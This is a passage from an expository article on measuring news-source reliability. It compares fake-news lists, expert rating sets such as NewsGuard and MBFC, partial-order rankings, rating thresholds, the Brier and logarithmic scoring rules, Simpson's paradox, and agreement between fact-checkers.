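With Alexa's list of mainstream sites, scandals appeared to raise the share of fake news under the Zimdars list but lower it under PolitiFact's. Scandals give both fake-news and mainstream sites something to write about, so the direction depends on which coverage grows more, and a few sites could change it. Timing also made the effect harder to estimate, because the days after a scandal were often also the days after a scheduled event. The second debate came two days after the release of Trump's *Access Hollywood* tape, and election day came two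 days after news about the FBI's inquiry into Clinton's emails.

### Why comparisons hold up better

Suppose a narrow list contains only sites that invent stories, and a broad list adds many mixed sites. An analyst applies both lists to 1,000 news tweets from June and 1,000 from October.

| | June | October |
|---|---|---|
| Tweets linking to sites on both lists | 20 | 40 |
| Tweets linking to sites on the broad list only | 180 | 260 |
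| Tweets linking to mainstream sites | 800 | 700 |
| Share of fake news, narrow list | 2% | 4% |
| Share of fake news, broad list | 20% | 30% |

The level in June is ten times as high on the broad list as on the narrow one, but both lists show an increase. The level rises by 2 points on the narrow list, which doubles it, and by 10 points on the broad list, which raises it by half.

The broad list's share is the narrow list's share plus the extra sites' share. The two lists can therefore show opposite trends only if the extra sites' share moves in the opposite direction from the narrow list's share, and by more. If tweets linking to the extra sites had fallen from 180 to 150, the broad list's share would have dropped from 20 to 19 percent while the narrow list's share still doubled.

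The same reasoning applies to lists that miss many sites. Let c₁ be the proportion of fake-news links that a list catches in one group of tweets, and c₂ the proportion it catches in another. Then:

measured ratio = (c₂/c₁) × true ratio

A list that catches only a quarter of the fake-news links in each group greatly underestimates the level of fake news in both, but the ratio between the groups is still correct because the two proportions cancel. An incomplete list can therefore be used to compare groups as long as it misses about the same proportion of fake-news links in each.

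Lasser, Aroyehun and colleagues (2022), in *Social media sharing of low-quality news sources by political elites*, applied two databases to the same tweets by members of the US Congress. One was from NewsGuard, a company that scores news sites from 0 to 100 and treats those below 60 as untrustworthy. The team compiled the other from several sources. According to the preprint, *Social media sharing by political elites* (2022), these included MBFC, PolitiFact and Zimdars, and the merged list labeled 2,170 of 4,767 sites untrustworthy.

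Between 2016–2018 and 2020–2022, the share of Republicans' links that went to untrustworthy sites rose from 2.4 to 5.5 percent under NewsGuard and from 5.9 to 11.3 percent under the merged list. The share was about twice as high under the merged list, but it roughly doubled over time under both.

Later work by some of the same researchers suggests that even this trend depends on the label. In *Best practices for source-based research on misinformation and news trustworthiness using NewsGuard* (2025), Lühring, Metzler and colleagues examined how NewsGuard's database had changed over time. Their conference slides, *Best Practices for Source-Based Research on News Trustworthiness* (2025), report that average scores give stable results whichever version of the database an analyst uses, but that the trustworthy/untrustworthy label can distort trends. Their example is a spike in Republicans' links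 to untrustworthy sites after 2020.

When a site crosses the threshold, every link to it changes label too. Lasser and colleagues also found a decline in the quality of Republicans' links without relying on that label. The average NewsGuard score of those links fell from 89.9 to 85.2, while the Democrats' average stayed at about 94 or 95. The evidence that Republicans' links declined in quality is therefore stronger than the evidence that their untrustworthy links doubled.

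Comparisons between two websites can be checked the same way. *What did Elon change?* (2025) compares the sources cited by Wikipedia and Grokipedia, the AI-written encyclopedia from Elon Musk's company xAI. Under a set of scores that combines several expert ratings, 27.4 percent of Wikipedia's citations were to high-quality sources, compared with 21.3 percent of Grokipedia's. Wikipedia editors' own list of rated sources gave roughly similar results. But neither set of ratings covers most of the citations, so both could miss the same difference among the unrated ones.

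### When a comparison fails

Whether the left or the right appears to share more fake news can depend on how fully a list covers each side's sites. Suppose 60 of every 1,000 links shared by left-wing users go to left-wing fake-news sites, and 100 of every 1,000 shared by right-wing users go to right-wing ones. With a list that covers 80 percent of each side's fake-news links, the counts are 48 for the left and 80 for the right. Another list's compilers might know the left-wing sites better, so that it covers 90 percent of the left-wing links and 40 percent of the right-wing ones. The counts are then 54 and 40, and the left looks worse.

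Bozarth and colleagues found some evidence of such a tilt in one list. Among sites on at least one of the five lists, conservative sites were more likely than liberal ones to be on Allcott's, although the difference was significant only at the lenient 10 percent level. Ideology didn't predict whether a site was on the other four lists. This check can't detect a tilt that all five lists share, because a site that every compiler missed isn't in the data.

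Real comparisons can conflict too. Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery (2026), in *Measuring Google AI Overviews*, ran 55,393 popular searches and found that the sites cited in AI Overviews, the AI-written summaries above Google's search results, were more credible than those on the first page of ordinary results. They note that earlier research using MBFC's ratings had found the opposite.

*The Rise of AI Search* (2026) combined MBFC's medium-credibility sites with its low-credibility ones, much like counting mixed sites as fake. Combining the two groups would make the summaries look worse than a finer scale would if they cited many middling sites and few of the worst. The ratings also covered only about a fifth of the sites. Xu and colleagues instead used a continuous score, arguing that broad categories hide differences between the sites within them. The two studies also used different searches,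 so the ratings may not fully explain their conflicting results. Applying both kinds of rating to one set of search results would show how much of the conflict comes from the ratings.

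## Six sets of ratings compared outlet by outlet

A trend across a million tweets can hold even when the lists used to measure it disagree about hundreds of sites. But someone deciding whether to believe a news story usually needs to know whether experts agree about just one or two outlets. *High level of correspondence across different news domain quality rating sets* (Lin, Lasser and colleagues, 2023) compared six sets of expert ratings of news websites.

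| Set | Sites rated | What the raters judged |
|---|---|---|
| NewsGuard | 8,178 | Nine weighted criteria on credibility and openness |
| Lasser and colleagues | 4,767 | Accuracy and transparency, from merged lists |
| MBFC | 3,216 | Factual reporting and bias |
| Iffy Index | 1,388 | Unreliable sites only, taken from MBFC's low ratings |
| Ad Fontes Media | 283 | Reliability and bias of articles, each read by analysts from the left, right and centre |
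| Fact-checkers | 60 | How much eight professional fact-checkers trusted each site |

Together, the sets cover 11,520 sites. Lin and colleagues rescaled each set to run from 0 (lowest quality) to 1 (highest). The Iffy Index lists only bad sites, so they gave every listed site a 0 and every other site a 1.

The six sets are not all independent, because three of them share some material. The Iffy Index comes from MBFC, and Lasser's team also used MBFC when merging its lists. Experts or professional raters produced all six sets, and lay or partisan raters might order the sites differently.

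### Correlation and the combined score

The team measured agreement with the correlation coefficient, r. For two sets with scores x and y, and averages x̄ and ȳ:

r = Σ(x − x̄)(y − ȳ) / √(Σ(x − x̄)² × Σ(y − ȳ)²)

The sums cover the sites that both sets rated. The value of r is 1 if the sites' two scores, plotted against each other, fall exactly on a rising straight line, and 0 if the scores have no straight-line relation. Squaring r gives the share of the variation in one set that a straight-line prediction from the other accounts for.

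The correlation (r) between pairs of sets ranged from 0.32 to 0.86, so one set accounted for about 10 to 74 percent of the variance in the other. Lin and colleagues call this substantial agreement, which fits the highest correlations better than the lowest.

A high r does not mean that two sets of ratings will give a site the same label. If one set gave every site half the score that another did, r would be 1, but no site could reach a threshold of 0.60 on the lower-scoring set. A mixture of very good and very bad sites also tends to raise r. Almost any competent rater will put Reuters above Natural News, the site with the lowest combined score in the study, and agreement on such easy comparisons can hide disagreement about the sites in between.

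Bozarth's team had found much less agreement: about half of the fake-news sites appeared on only one of its five lists. Lin and colleagues attribute this to the team's method, which counted overlap between lists. That method treats a site on only one list as a disagreement, even if the other compilers never looked at it.

The team then combined the ratings into a single score using principal component analysis. In a table with a row for each site and a column for each kind of rating, the first principal component is the weighted sum of the columns that captures the most variation among the sites. It captured 68 percent of that variation here, and would have captured nearly all of it if the columns had risen and fallen together.

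That figure partly reflects how the team built the table. Three of the sets rate several qualities, and the team added averages and minimums of those ratings, which made 16 columns from six sources. Some of these columns partly repeat one another, which makes a single component look more dominant. Most of the ratings were also missing. The fact-checkers, for example, had rated only 60 of the 11,520 sites. The team used a program to estimate the missing ratings from the others, ran it with different settings, and kept the version whose sets correlated best on average. In simulations the method recovered missing ratings fairly well, but its estimates are derived from the other columns and don't add independent expert opinions.

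### Keeping only the unanimous rankings

Another way to combine the sets comes from welfare economists, who want to compare how well off people are without agreeing on a common scale. Earlier work mostly assumed that such comparisons were either fully possible or impossible, but *Interpersonal Aggregation and Partial Comparability* (Sen, 1970) analysed the cases in between. In his Nobel lecture, Sen (1999) said that comparisons may be only partial, "often based on the intersection of different points of view", and can still make a major difference to social judgments. *Separable social welfare evaluation without completeness* (Miyagishima and Yoshida, 2026) applies the idea to problems such as pandemic policy, where people disagree about how much inequality matters.

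The rule is to rank news outlet A at or above outlet B only if every set of ratings does. The result is a partial order, a ranking that leaves some pairs unranked because the sets disagree about them.

Foster, McGillivray and Seth (2012), in *Rank Robustness of Composite Indices*, prove that this rule is equivalent to trying every possible weighting. If A is ahead of B on every set, as with the Courier and the Ledger, no weighting can reverse the order, but if B is ahead on even one set, giving that set all the weight puts B ahead overall. They also show that rescaling the ratings doesn't change these rankings if it keeps the order within each set. The partial order therefore doesn't depend on how Lin's team converted the ratings to a scale from 0 to 1, whereas averages and thresholds do.

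The study prints example scores for twelve outlets. These are the ten that both Ad Fontes and the fact-checkers rated:

| Outlet | NewsGuard | MBFC | Ad Fontes | Fact-checkers | Lasser | Iffy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| New York Times | 1.00 | 0.83 | 0.81 | 1.00 | 0.88 | 1 |
| Washington Post | – | 0.75 | 0.81 | 1.00 | 0.88 | 1 |
| Chicago Tribune | 0.92 | 0.83 | 0.90 | 0.58 | 0.88 | 1 |
| USA Today | – | 0.92 | 0.89 | 0.73 | 0.88 | 1 |
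| Fox News | 0.57 | 0.58 | 0.61 | 0.48 | 0.50 | 0 |
| Common Dreams | – | 0.75 | 0.60 | 0.03 | 0.38 | 1 |
| Raw Story | – | 0.58 | 0.53 | 0.10 | 0.38 | 1 |
| Breitbart | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.51 | 0.18 | 0.00 | 0 |
| Newsmax | – | 0.50 | 0.49 | 0.14 | 0.00 | 0 |
| Before It's News | 0.00 | 0.42 | 0.01 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0 |

NewsGuard allows researchers to publish only five example scores, so only five outlets have a full row. Of the ten pairs these five outlets form, nine are ranked. The New York Times and the Chicago Tribune both rank above Fox News, Fox News above Breitbart, and Breitbart above Before It's News. (Some of these rankings include ties. Fox News and Breitbart both score 0 on Iffy, for example.)

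The Times and the Tribune are the unranked pair. NewsGuard and the fact-checkers rate the Times higher, Ad Fontes rates the Tribune higher (0.90 to 0.81), and the two are tied in the other three sets.

Without NewsGuard, all ten outlets can be compared on the remaining five sets. Common Dreams, a left-wing site, scores higher than Breitbart on four of these, but the fact-checkers gave Breitbart 0.18 and Common Dreams 0.03, so the pair is unranked.

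The ten outlets form 45 pairs, of which 33 are ranked. The ranked pairs include all 24 that match one of the four newspapers against one of the other six outlets, but only 9 of the remaining 21. The experts agree about which outlets belong in the upper group, but they agree much less about the order within each group. The share of 33 in 45 depends on which outlets the team chose as examples, so it doesn't show what share of pairs would be ranked among the other 11,500 sites.

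Foster, McGillivray and Seth, in *Composite Indices*, link the share of such unanimous rankings to a different measure of correlation, Kendall's tau. For two sets of ratings without ties, tau is the share of pairs that both sets put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders, so a tau of 0.8 means they agree on 90 percent of pairs. Adding another set of ratings can never create a unanimous ranking, so NewsGuard's unpublished scores could undo some of the 33 rankings but could not add to them.

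### Leaving out one set

Removing a set can add rankings, but how many depends heavily on which set goes:

| Set left out | Pairs ranked, out of 45 |
|---|---|
| None | 33 |
| MBFC | 33 |
| Lasser | 33 |
| Iffy | 34 |
| Ad Fontes | 35 |
| Fact-checkers | 42 |

Without the fact-checkers' ratings, Common Dreams ranks above Breitbart, and only three pairs remain unranked: the Tribune and USA Today, Fox News and Common Dreams, and Fox News and Raw Story.

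Dropping a set of ratings never reverses a unanimous ranking, but when the sets disagree about two outlets, dropping one can leave the rest agreed on either outlet. Among the five sets without NewsGuard, dropping Ad Fontes puts the Times above the Tribune, while dropping the fact-checkers puts the Tribune above the Times. An analyst who looked at the results first could decide which outlet ranks higher by choosing which set to drop.

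Analysts who drop a set therefore need a reason that doesn't depend on which outlets would benefit. The case for dropping the fact-checkers' ratings is weak. They rated few sites and gave each one an overall trust rating instead of working through a list of criteria, but they may have noticed something the other raters missed.

The case against the Iffy column is much stronger, because a site can score 1 there simply by not being on the list. What Does It Mean, an obscure site, scores 0.11 from MBFC and 0 from both Lasser's team and the fact-checkers, but 1 on Iffy. Under the strict rule, that 1 alone stops Fox News from ranking above the site.

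Foster and colleagues also offer a middle course between demanding unanimity and trusting one set of weights. Start with equal weights, and let a critic reassign a share s of the total weight however they like. If A is one outlet's average lead over another, and B is the largest lead that any single set gives the other outlet, the ranking holds as long as:

s ≤ A / (A + B)

Common Dreams leads Breitbart by 0.314 on average, but the fact-checkers favour Breitbart by 0.15. Common Dreams therefore stays ahead until the critic controls 68 percent of the weight. The Times's average lead over the Tribune across all six sets holds until the critic controls 43 percent, and Common Dreams's average lead over Fox News holds only until the critic controls 21 percent. The strict partial order leaves all three pairs unranked, although an analyst would have to distort the weights far more to reverse some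 of them than others.

### Where the threshold falls

Many researchers have adopted NewsGuard's threshold of 60, or 0.60 on Lin's scale. At 0.60, Fox News passes on one of the six sets, Ad Fontes, where it scores 0.61. It fails on the other five, but by only 0.03 on NewsGuard and 0.02 on MBFC. At 0.50, it would pass on four. Breitbart fails on all six at 0.60 but passes on three at 0.50. Moving the threshold changes both outlets' labels, but Fox News still ranks above Breitbart.

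An outlet's label is less likely to change between sets if its ratings are far from the threshold. With the threshold at 0.60, the New York Times, the Washington Post and USA Today pass in every published set, while Breitbart, Newsmax and Before It's News fail in every one. The other four outlets pass in some sets and fail in others. The Chicago Tribune fails only with the fact-checkers, who gave it 0.58.

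Lin and colleagues report that 80 percent of the sites rated by the fact-checkers score below 0.60, compared with 29 percent of those rated by Ad Fontes. They use this to show that one threshold means different things on different scales. But the fact-checkers and Ad Fontes also rated different sites. The fact-checkers' 60 included 22 hyperpartisan sites and 18 that published fake news, so raters would be likely to mark down two-thirds of them.

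The ten outlets in the table allow a fairer comparison, because both groups rated all of them. The fact-checkers rated seven below 0.60, and Ad Fontes rated four below it. The scales still differ, but on these outlets the gap is smaller than the one between 80 and 29 percent.

Researchers who use the same ratings also choose different thresholds. Two studies of the social network Bluesky used NewsGuard scores. *MurkySky* (2025) counts every site below 60 as unreliable, while *A longitudinal analysis of misinformation, polarization and toxicity on Bluesky* (2025) counts sites at 30 or below as low-credibility and those above 60 as mainstream. A site scoring 57, like Fox News in Lin's table, is unreliable in *MurkySky* and belongs to neither group in the other study.

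*Misinformation and Polarization around COVID-19 vaccines in France, Germany, and Italy* (2024) leaves out sites with middle scores on the grounds that many sites in its data scored either 30 or lower or 60 or higher. Leaving these sites out avoids labelling doubtful cases, but those cases can include outlets with very large audiences, like the mixed sites in Bozarth's study.

Other methods group outlets differently. McElroy, de Oliveira and Brogly (2025), in *Classification of worldwide news articles by perceived quality, 2018-2024*, divided 579 sites at the median, so half counted as lower-quality however good the sites were overall. *Tracking the Takes and Trajectories of English-Language News Narratives* (2025) used MBFC's categories, which rate Fox News, the New York Post and the Guardian all as "mixed". Yet in the table where Lin's team filled the gaps with estimates, the Guardian scores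 higher than Fox News on all five published sets.

### Two organisations' labels on the same material

*A Structured Analysis of Journalistic Evaluations for News Source Reliability* (Pratelli and Petrocchi, 2022) compared NewsGuard's labels for 31 Italian outlets with those of the Global Disinformation Index (GDI), which rates the risk that a site carries disinformation. It used a threshold of 60 for NewsGuard and 50 for GDI.

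| | GDI: reliable | GDI: unreliable |
|---|---|---|
| NewsGuard: reliable | 20 | 7 |
| NewsGuard: unreliable | 0 | 4 |

The labels agree for 24 outlets, or 77 percent. Because both organisations pass most outlets, labels assigned at random in the same proportions would agree about 61 percent of the time. In all seven disagreements, NewsGuard passes an outlet that GDI fails. GDI may simply be stricter, in which case lowering its threshold would remove some of the conflict. The two organisations may also rank the outlets differently, which can't be determined from the labels alone.

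Pratelli and Petrocchi also paired up the criteria behind the two organisations' scores. The organisations agreed on biased articles and sensational language for 30 of the 31 outlets, but on statements of editorial independence for only 7 and on funding for only 6. This is odd, since it looks easier to check whether a site names its funders than whether an article is biased.

Pratelli and Petrocchi suggest several explanations. The organisations may have applied similar criteria differently, and their raters had different training. Pratelli and Petrocchi, who themselves worked on the GDI ratings, are computer scientists, whereas NewsGuard uses journalists. The ratings also date from different times. An analyst who cares only about the content of articles could thus find that the two organisations agree closely, while one who cares about openness would find that they disagree widely.

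Conclusions about many sites at once can hold despite such disagreements when the effect is large. Greene, Pisharody and colleagues (2024), in *Current engagement with unreliable sites from web search driven by navigational search*, studied about 14 billion pages of Bing results to see whether people reach unreliable sites because the search engine leads them there or because they are looking for those sites. Searches that named an unreliable site made up less than 2 percent of all searches in each of their two samples, but led to more than 82 percent of the visits to unreliable sites.

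Greene's team ran the analysis with NewsGuard's labels and again with MBFC's, and reached consistent conclusions. One reason is that the difference they measured was so large. In one sample, people went on to an unreliable site after 93 percent of the searches that named such a site and after 0.3 percent of other searches.

The study's design also helps keep the finding stable. If MBFC rates a site as reliable and NewsGuard doesn't, switching to MBFC removes both visits to that site and searches for its name from the unreliable totals. The two figures therefore tend to move together, so repeating the analysis with MBFC was a fairly weak test.

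### What averaging gains and loses

A serious practical weakness of the partial order is that it covers few sites. Only 44 sites have ratings from both NewsGuard and the fact-checkers, so a partial order that required all six sets could include at most 44 of the 11,520. Comparing each pair on whatever sets they share would cover more sites, but many pairs would count as unanimous only because a single set had rated both.

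Lin's combined score covers every site, which helps a researcher who needs a number for every link in a dataset. Averaging also reduces the influence of errors that only one group of raters makes. The published score leaves out NewsGuard's ratings because the company insisted, though the team found very similar results with them included.

Some of those answers are close to arbitrary. The combined score is 0.54 for Common Dreams and 0.53 for Fox News. Common Dreams scores higher in two of the five published sets, and Fox News in the other three. A simple average of the five puts Common Dreams ahead by 0.55 to 0.43, but without the Iffy column Fox News leads by 0.54 to 0.44.

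The order of the New York Times and the Chicago Tribune also depends on how the ratings are combined. The combined score puts the Tribune ahead by 0.87 to 0.86, while a simple average of the same five sets puts the Times ahead by 0.90 to 0.84. In both cases the partial order leaves the pair unranked, which describes the evidence better than a lead of 0.01.

The fact-checking organisation Science Feedback extended averaging to 24,118 sites in its *Consensus Credibility Scores*, a later dataset inspired by Lin's work. It converted dozens of lists to a scale from 0 to 1 and took the mean for each site. One of the lists is Lin's combined score, which already includes MBFC and Ad Fontes ratings. Those ratings also enter the average separately, so some raters' opinions count more than once. A partial order avoids this problem because duplicates make no difference under the strict rule.

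Averaging also requires someone to turn words into numbers. In its technical appendix, Science Feedback explains that an analyst scored newspapers based on their descriptions in the French weekly *Courrier International*. The German tabloid *Bild*, which the weekly described as more impressive for its circulation than its quality, received 0.5. MBFC's "mixed" rating became 0.4. Other numbers would also be reasonable, and would change the average. *From Composite Indicators to Partial Orders*, a chapter on data that have an order but no natural units, criticises composite scores on these grounds and calls their results arbitrary and questionable.

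Science Feedback suggests that future versions might give less weight to raters who are often far from the consensus. This would reduce the effect of careless raters, but it would also penalise a rater who was right when the others were wrong. In Lin's six sets, this change might well give the fact-checkers less weight, even though the ratings don't show that the fact-checkers are the ones who are mistaken.

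Lin and colleagues concede that averaging can't remove a bias that all the sets share. The partial order can't either. If every group of raters undervalued small local papers, those papers would have low averages, and every set would rank them below larger papers. More ratings from people with the same bias would only make the result look more certain. Detecting such a bias takes evidence from outside the ratings, such as how often an outlet's published claims turn out to be true.

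## Track records under rival scoring rules and reference classes

A source's track record is checked against events, so it seems to provide the outside evidence that expert ratings lack. An analyst comparing two records still has to choose a scoring rule, which sets how much each mistake counts, and a reference class, which sets which claims belong in the record. Either choice can change which source ranks higher, even when nobody disputes the facts.

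### Two scores for the same twenty claims

Suppose two sources give probabilities for the same twenty claims, all of which turn out to be true. Source A gives every claim a probability of 0.75. Source B gives nineteen of them 0.99 and the other 0.001.

The Brier score is the mean squared difference between the probability a source gave each claim and the outcome (1 for true, 0 for false). The logarithmic score is the average of −ln q, where q is the probability the source gave to what happened. Lower is better on both.

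| | Brier score | Logarithmic score |
|---|---|---|
| Source A | 0.0625 | 0.288 |
| Source B | 0.050 | 0.355 |

B wins on the Brier score but A wins on the logarithmic score, because the two rules penalize the one claim that B got badly wrong differently. No claim can add more than 1 to a Brier total. B's mistake adds 0.998 and its other nineteen claims add almost nothing, while A's caution adds 0.0625 for each of the twenty claims, or 1.25 in all. The logarithmic penalty has no upper limit, and B's mistake adds 6.9, more than A's total of 5.8 for all twenty claims. If B had given that claim a probability of 0.004 instead of 0.001, B would have won on both scores.

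According to *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation* (2025), the forecasting site Good Judgment Open uses the Brier score, while another, Metaculus, uses the logarithmic score.

Newspapers seldom state probabilities. An analyst could treat a flat statement as a probability of 1, in which case the Brier score is the share of statements that were false. But the logarithmic score is then infinite after a single error, so every paper with an error ranks equally last. To avoid this, the analyst has to assign flat statements a lower probability, such as 0.95, and that choice also affects the scores.

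### What a proper rule guarantees

Statisticians usually want a scoring rule to be proper, which means that forecasters get their best expected score by stating the probability they hold, as Gneiting and Raftery (2005) explain in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*. A rule that penalizes the absolute, unsquared difference between the stated probability and the outcome is not proper. Someone who thinks a claim is 75 percent likely expects a penalty of 0.375 for saying so but only 0.25 for claiming to be certain, so the rule encourages exaggeration.

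The Brier score is proper. If p is the forecaster's real probability and f the stated one, the expected loss is p(1 − f)² + (1 − p)f². Its slope with respect to f is 2(f − p), so the loss is lowest when f equals p. The logarithmic score is also proper, so requiring a proper score doesn't settle the choice between A and B.

Under a proper scoring rule, nobody can expect to beat a forecaster who states the true probabilities, but propriety doesn't determine how two forecasters rank when both state the wrong ones. Machete (2011) quotes the statistician Savage, who wrote that criteria for choosing among scoring rules "must arise out of departures of actual subjects from the ideal".

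Merkle and Steyvers (2013), in *Choosing a strictly proper scoring rule*, set out some mathematics that shows which departures each rule counts most. It connects the choice of rule to the decision threshold a/(a + b) from the discussion of inductive risk. Suppose a reader accepts a claim only if its probability is above a threshold t. If the losses from the two kinds of mistake add up to 1, accepting a false claim costs this reader t and rejecting a true one costs 1 − t. A proper rule for true-or-false claims adds up these losses over readers with every possible threshold, giving each threshold a weight ω(t). When a claim with stated probability f proves true, the loss is:

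loss = ∫ (1 − t) ω(t) dt, from t = f to t = 1

The integral starts at f because readers with thresholds above f would have rejected the claim. Equal weights, ω(t) = 1, give (1 − f)²/2, which is half the Brier loss and so ranks sources as the Brier loss does. Weights of 1/(t(1 − t)) give −ln f, the logarithmic loss. These weights are about 25 times as large at a threshold of 0.01 as at 0.5.

In the example, readers with thresholds between 0.75 and 0.99 do better with B, because they accept nineteen true claims from B and none from A. Readers with thresholds between 0.001 and 0.75 do slightly better with A, accepting all twenty instead of nineteen. The logarithmic score favours A because it gives great weight to readers with thresholds near zero, such as an engineer who evacuates a building on a 1 percent chance of a gas leak. Choosing a rule therefore means choosing whose mistakes matter most,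 which is a version of Rudner's point about thresholds. A reader who knows her own threshold can skip both scores and use B if it is 0.9 or A if it is 0.5.

### Rankings of students and forecasters

How often this matters depends on the data. *Some Comparisons among Quadratic, Spherical, and Logarithmic Scoring Rules* (Bickel, 2007) compares the logarithmic score with the spherical score and the quadratic score, which ranks people exactly as the Brier score does. On a single question with two possible answers, all three rules put everyone in the same order. With more answers the rankings can differ, because only the logarithmic score ignores how a forecaster spread the remaining probability over the wrong answers.

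Suppose one student assigns a probability of 0.50 to the right answer and 0.50 to a single wrong answer, while another assigns 0.48 to the right answer and 0.26 to each of two wrong answers. The second student gets the better Brier score despite assigning less probability to the right answer. Bickel thinks students would find this unfair and recommends the logarithmic score where rank matters.

He also had five years of results from a Stanford exam in which 1,030 students gave probabilities to four possible answers on each of 15 questions. Changing the scoring rule hardly changed the students' order by total score, with correlations of 0.991 or higher. Rankings on individual questions changed more. On one question, a tenth of the students would have dropped by at least 21 percent of the ranking under the quadratic score.

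Merkle and Steyvers found far less agreement between the Brier and logarithmic scores when ranking ten people who had forecast the same 21 yes-or-no world events on a public website. The correlation between the two rankings was only 0.15. One forecaster, who tended to give extreme probabilities, came third under the Brier score and last under the logarithmic one.

Their published rankings show that the two rules agree on the order of 24 of the 45 pairs of forecasters. Adding a third proper rule, which emphasises high-probability forecasts, reduces this to 22. Five sets of expert ratings agreed on 33 of the 45 pairs of news outlets in Lin's table, so here three ways of scoring a factual record agreed on fewer pairs than five sets of opinions did. The sample is small, though, with ten forecasters and 21 questions, and some of the forecasters had nearly equal scores.

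The exam may have produced more agreement between the rules because the students knew that the logarithmic rule would determine their marks. This gave them a strong reason not to give a possible answer a probability near zero, and the rules' results are likely to differ less without such forecasts.

A broader conclusion, that the crowd's average forecast beats most individuals, held up better. Merkle and Steyvers compared the average with 624 individuals. It beat 519 of them, or 83 percent, under the Brier score and more than 80 percent under the logarithmic score. But under a proper rule that heavily penalises low probabilities for events that then happen, it beat only 333, or 53 percent. The average forecast was good at predicting that nothing would change and was penalised most when something did.

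Merkle and Steyvers don't claim that this last rule is sensible, and it gives almost the same score to any forecast between about 0.7 and 1. So whether the crowd's advantage counts as robust depends on whether the analyst considers every proper rule or only those in common use.

Merkle and Steyvers advise evaluators to decide first how bad a false alarm is compared with a missed event, then pick a rule that reflects this. In their data, rankings changed little between rules that weighted the two mistakes in the same moderate ratio. Still, the Brier and logarithmic scores had a correlation of 0.15, even though both treat the two mistakes symmetrically. Merkle and Steyvers grant that the strategy isn't foolproof.

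### Easy and hard claims

The choice of reference class can reverse a ranking of sources even under the simplest score, the share of claims that proved true. Suppose an analyst has sorted 100 claims from each of two invented newspapers, the Herald and the Gazette, into easy ones (such as last night's football results) and hard ones (such as why a bridge collapsed).

| | Herald | Gazette |
|---|---|---|
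| Easy claims | 19 of 20 right (95%) | 72 of 80 right (90%) |
| Hard claims | 48 of 80 right (60%) | 10 of 20 right (50%) |
| All claims | 67 of 100 right | 82 of 100 right |

The Herald has the better record on both easy and hard claims, but the Gazette has the better record overall. Statisticians call this Simpson's paradox. It arises because each paper's overall figure is weighted by how many easy and hard claims it made, and the Gazette made mostly easy ones. If both classes counted equally, the Herald would lead by 77.5 to 70 percent, and it would also lead under any other weighting that was the same for both papers.

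Both comparisons are legitimate. If a reader picks a claim at random from each paper and knows nothing else about it, they should expect the Gazette's to be right more often. But a reader who wants to know why the bridge collapsed should prefer the Herald, if these differences are real. Leads of 5 and 10 points could easily be due to chance, because one of the two groups in each comparison has only 20 claims.

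Dividing the claims more finely may not settle the matter either. Suppose the analyst splits the hard claims again:

| | Herald | Gazette |
|---|---|---|
| Fairly hard claims | 45 of 60 right (75%) | 4 of 5 right (80%) |
| Very hard claims | 3 of 20 right (15%) | 6 of 15 right (40%) |

Now the Gazette is ahead on both kinds of hard claim, although the Herald still has the better record on hard claims overall. Finer classes also contain fewer claims, and if the analyst keeps dividing them, each claim ends up in a class of its own with no track record.

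Philosophers call this the reference class problem. A claim belongs to many classes at once, and its probability of being true can change with the class. *The reference class problem is your problem too* (Hájek, 2007) argues that versions of all the main interpretations of probability face the problem, including the one that treats probability as a degree of belief. The usual view is that only frequentists face it, because they define probability as how often something happens within a class. An analyst who says that 0.6 is just how strongly she believes the Herald's account of the bridge still needs a reason to start from the paper's record on hard claims rather than its overall record of 0.67.

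*Resolving the reference class problem at scale* argues that when someone makes many predictions at once, statistical tools can greatly reduce the reference class problem, though they can't solve it for an individual case.

### When two fact-checkers judge the same claim

The examples so far assume that everyone knows which claims were true. For politicians and news outlets, analysts usually rely on fact-checkers' verdicts. Lim (2018), in *Checking how fact-checkers check*, compared two of the best-known fact-checkers, PolitiFact and the Washington Post's Fact Checker. She collected statements by candidates in the 2016 US presidential race and matched them by hand. Only about one in ten had a verdict from both.

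In her working paper, whose abstract appears in Marginal Revolution's *Checking how fact-checkers check?* (2017), she reported "little agreement" on the statements that both had checked, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.52. Kappa measures how far two raters agree beyond what chance would produce:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

If two raters would agree on half of all claims by chance but actually agree on 76 percent, their kappa is 0.26/0.5 = 0.52, compared with 0.42 for NewsGuard's and GDI's labels of the 31 Italian outlets. The published article's abstract is more favorable to the fact-checkers, reporting that they performed fairly well on clear-cut cases. They agreed less often on statements in the ambiguous middle of the scale.

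Lee, Xiong and colleagues (2023), in *"Fact-checking" fact checkers*, collected a much larger sample of 11,639 fact-checks by Snopes, a site that began by debunking rumours, and 10,710 by PolitiFact, all published between January 2016 and August 2022. A program matched claims that shared enough distinctive words, with a threshold the team had tuned on Lim's hand-matched statements. It found a PolitiFact match for 749 of the Snopes claims, or 6.4 percent.

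The two organisations gave the same rating to 521 of these, or 69.6 percent. Merging "mostly true" with "true" and "mostly false" with "false" raised the agreement to 74.2 percent. The team then went through the 228 differing ratings by hand:

| Reason for the difference | Claims |
|---|---|
| Snopes used one of its extra categories, such as "satire" or "miscaptioned" | 98 |
| The two focused on different aspects of the claim | 59 |
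| The claims were similar, but the key fact to check was different | 57 |
| Snopes called the claim unproven, and PolitiFact later found it false | 13 |
| The verdicts contradicted each other | 1 |

The one contradiction concerned a column in which the politician Ben Carson wrote that "anyone" involved in voter fraud should lose their citizenship and be deported. Snopes and PolitiFact both checked the claim that he had said this about illegal immigrants. Snopes took "anyone" to mean immigrants and rated the claim mostly true, while PolitiFact thought the word could cover any American and rated the claim mostly false.

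The two studies measured different things, so one contradiction in 749 is less at odds with a kappa of 0.52 than it seems. Lim looked at candidates' statements, which are often ambiguous, whereas many of the claims Snopes checks are rumours that are plainly true or false. Kappa also subtracts chance agreement, which is high when most verdicts are negative. Snopes rated 28.65 percent of all its claims true or mostly true, and PolitiFact 10.95 percent. If both had assigned those verdicts at random at those rates, they would have agreed about 67 percent of the time on whether a claim was true, counting every other verdict as "not true".

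Lee's team also checked the disagreements by hand, but not the agreements. The program had matched "five people died" in the Capitol riot with "only one person died", and the team rightly set that pair aside because the claims differ. If two equally different claims had both been rated false, the pair would have stayed in the count as an agreement.

The study makes a good case that Snopes and PolitiFact rarely reach opposite conclusions about the same facts. But smaller differences between their ratings still change the total when an analyst turns ratings into points. For instance, both organisations found that members of Congress had not given themselves a 21 percent pay rise, but Snopes rated the claim false, while PolitiFact rated it mostly false because office budgets had gone up.

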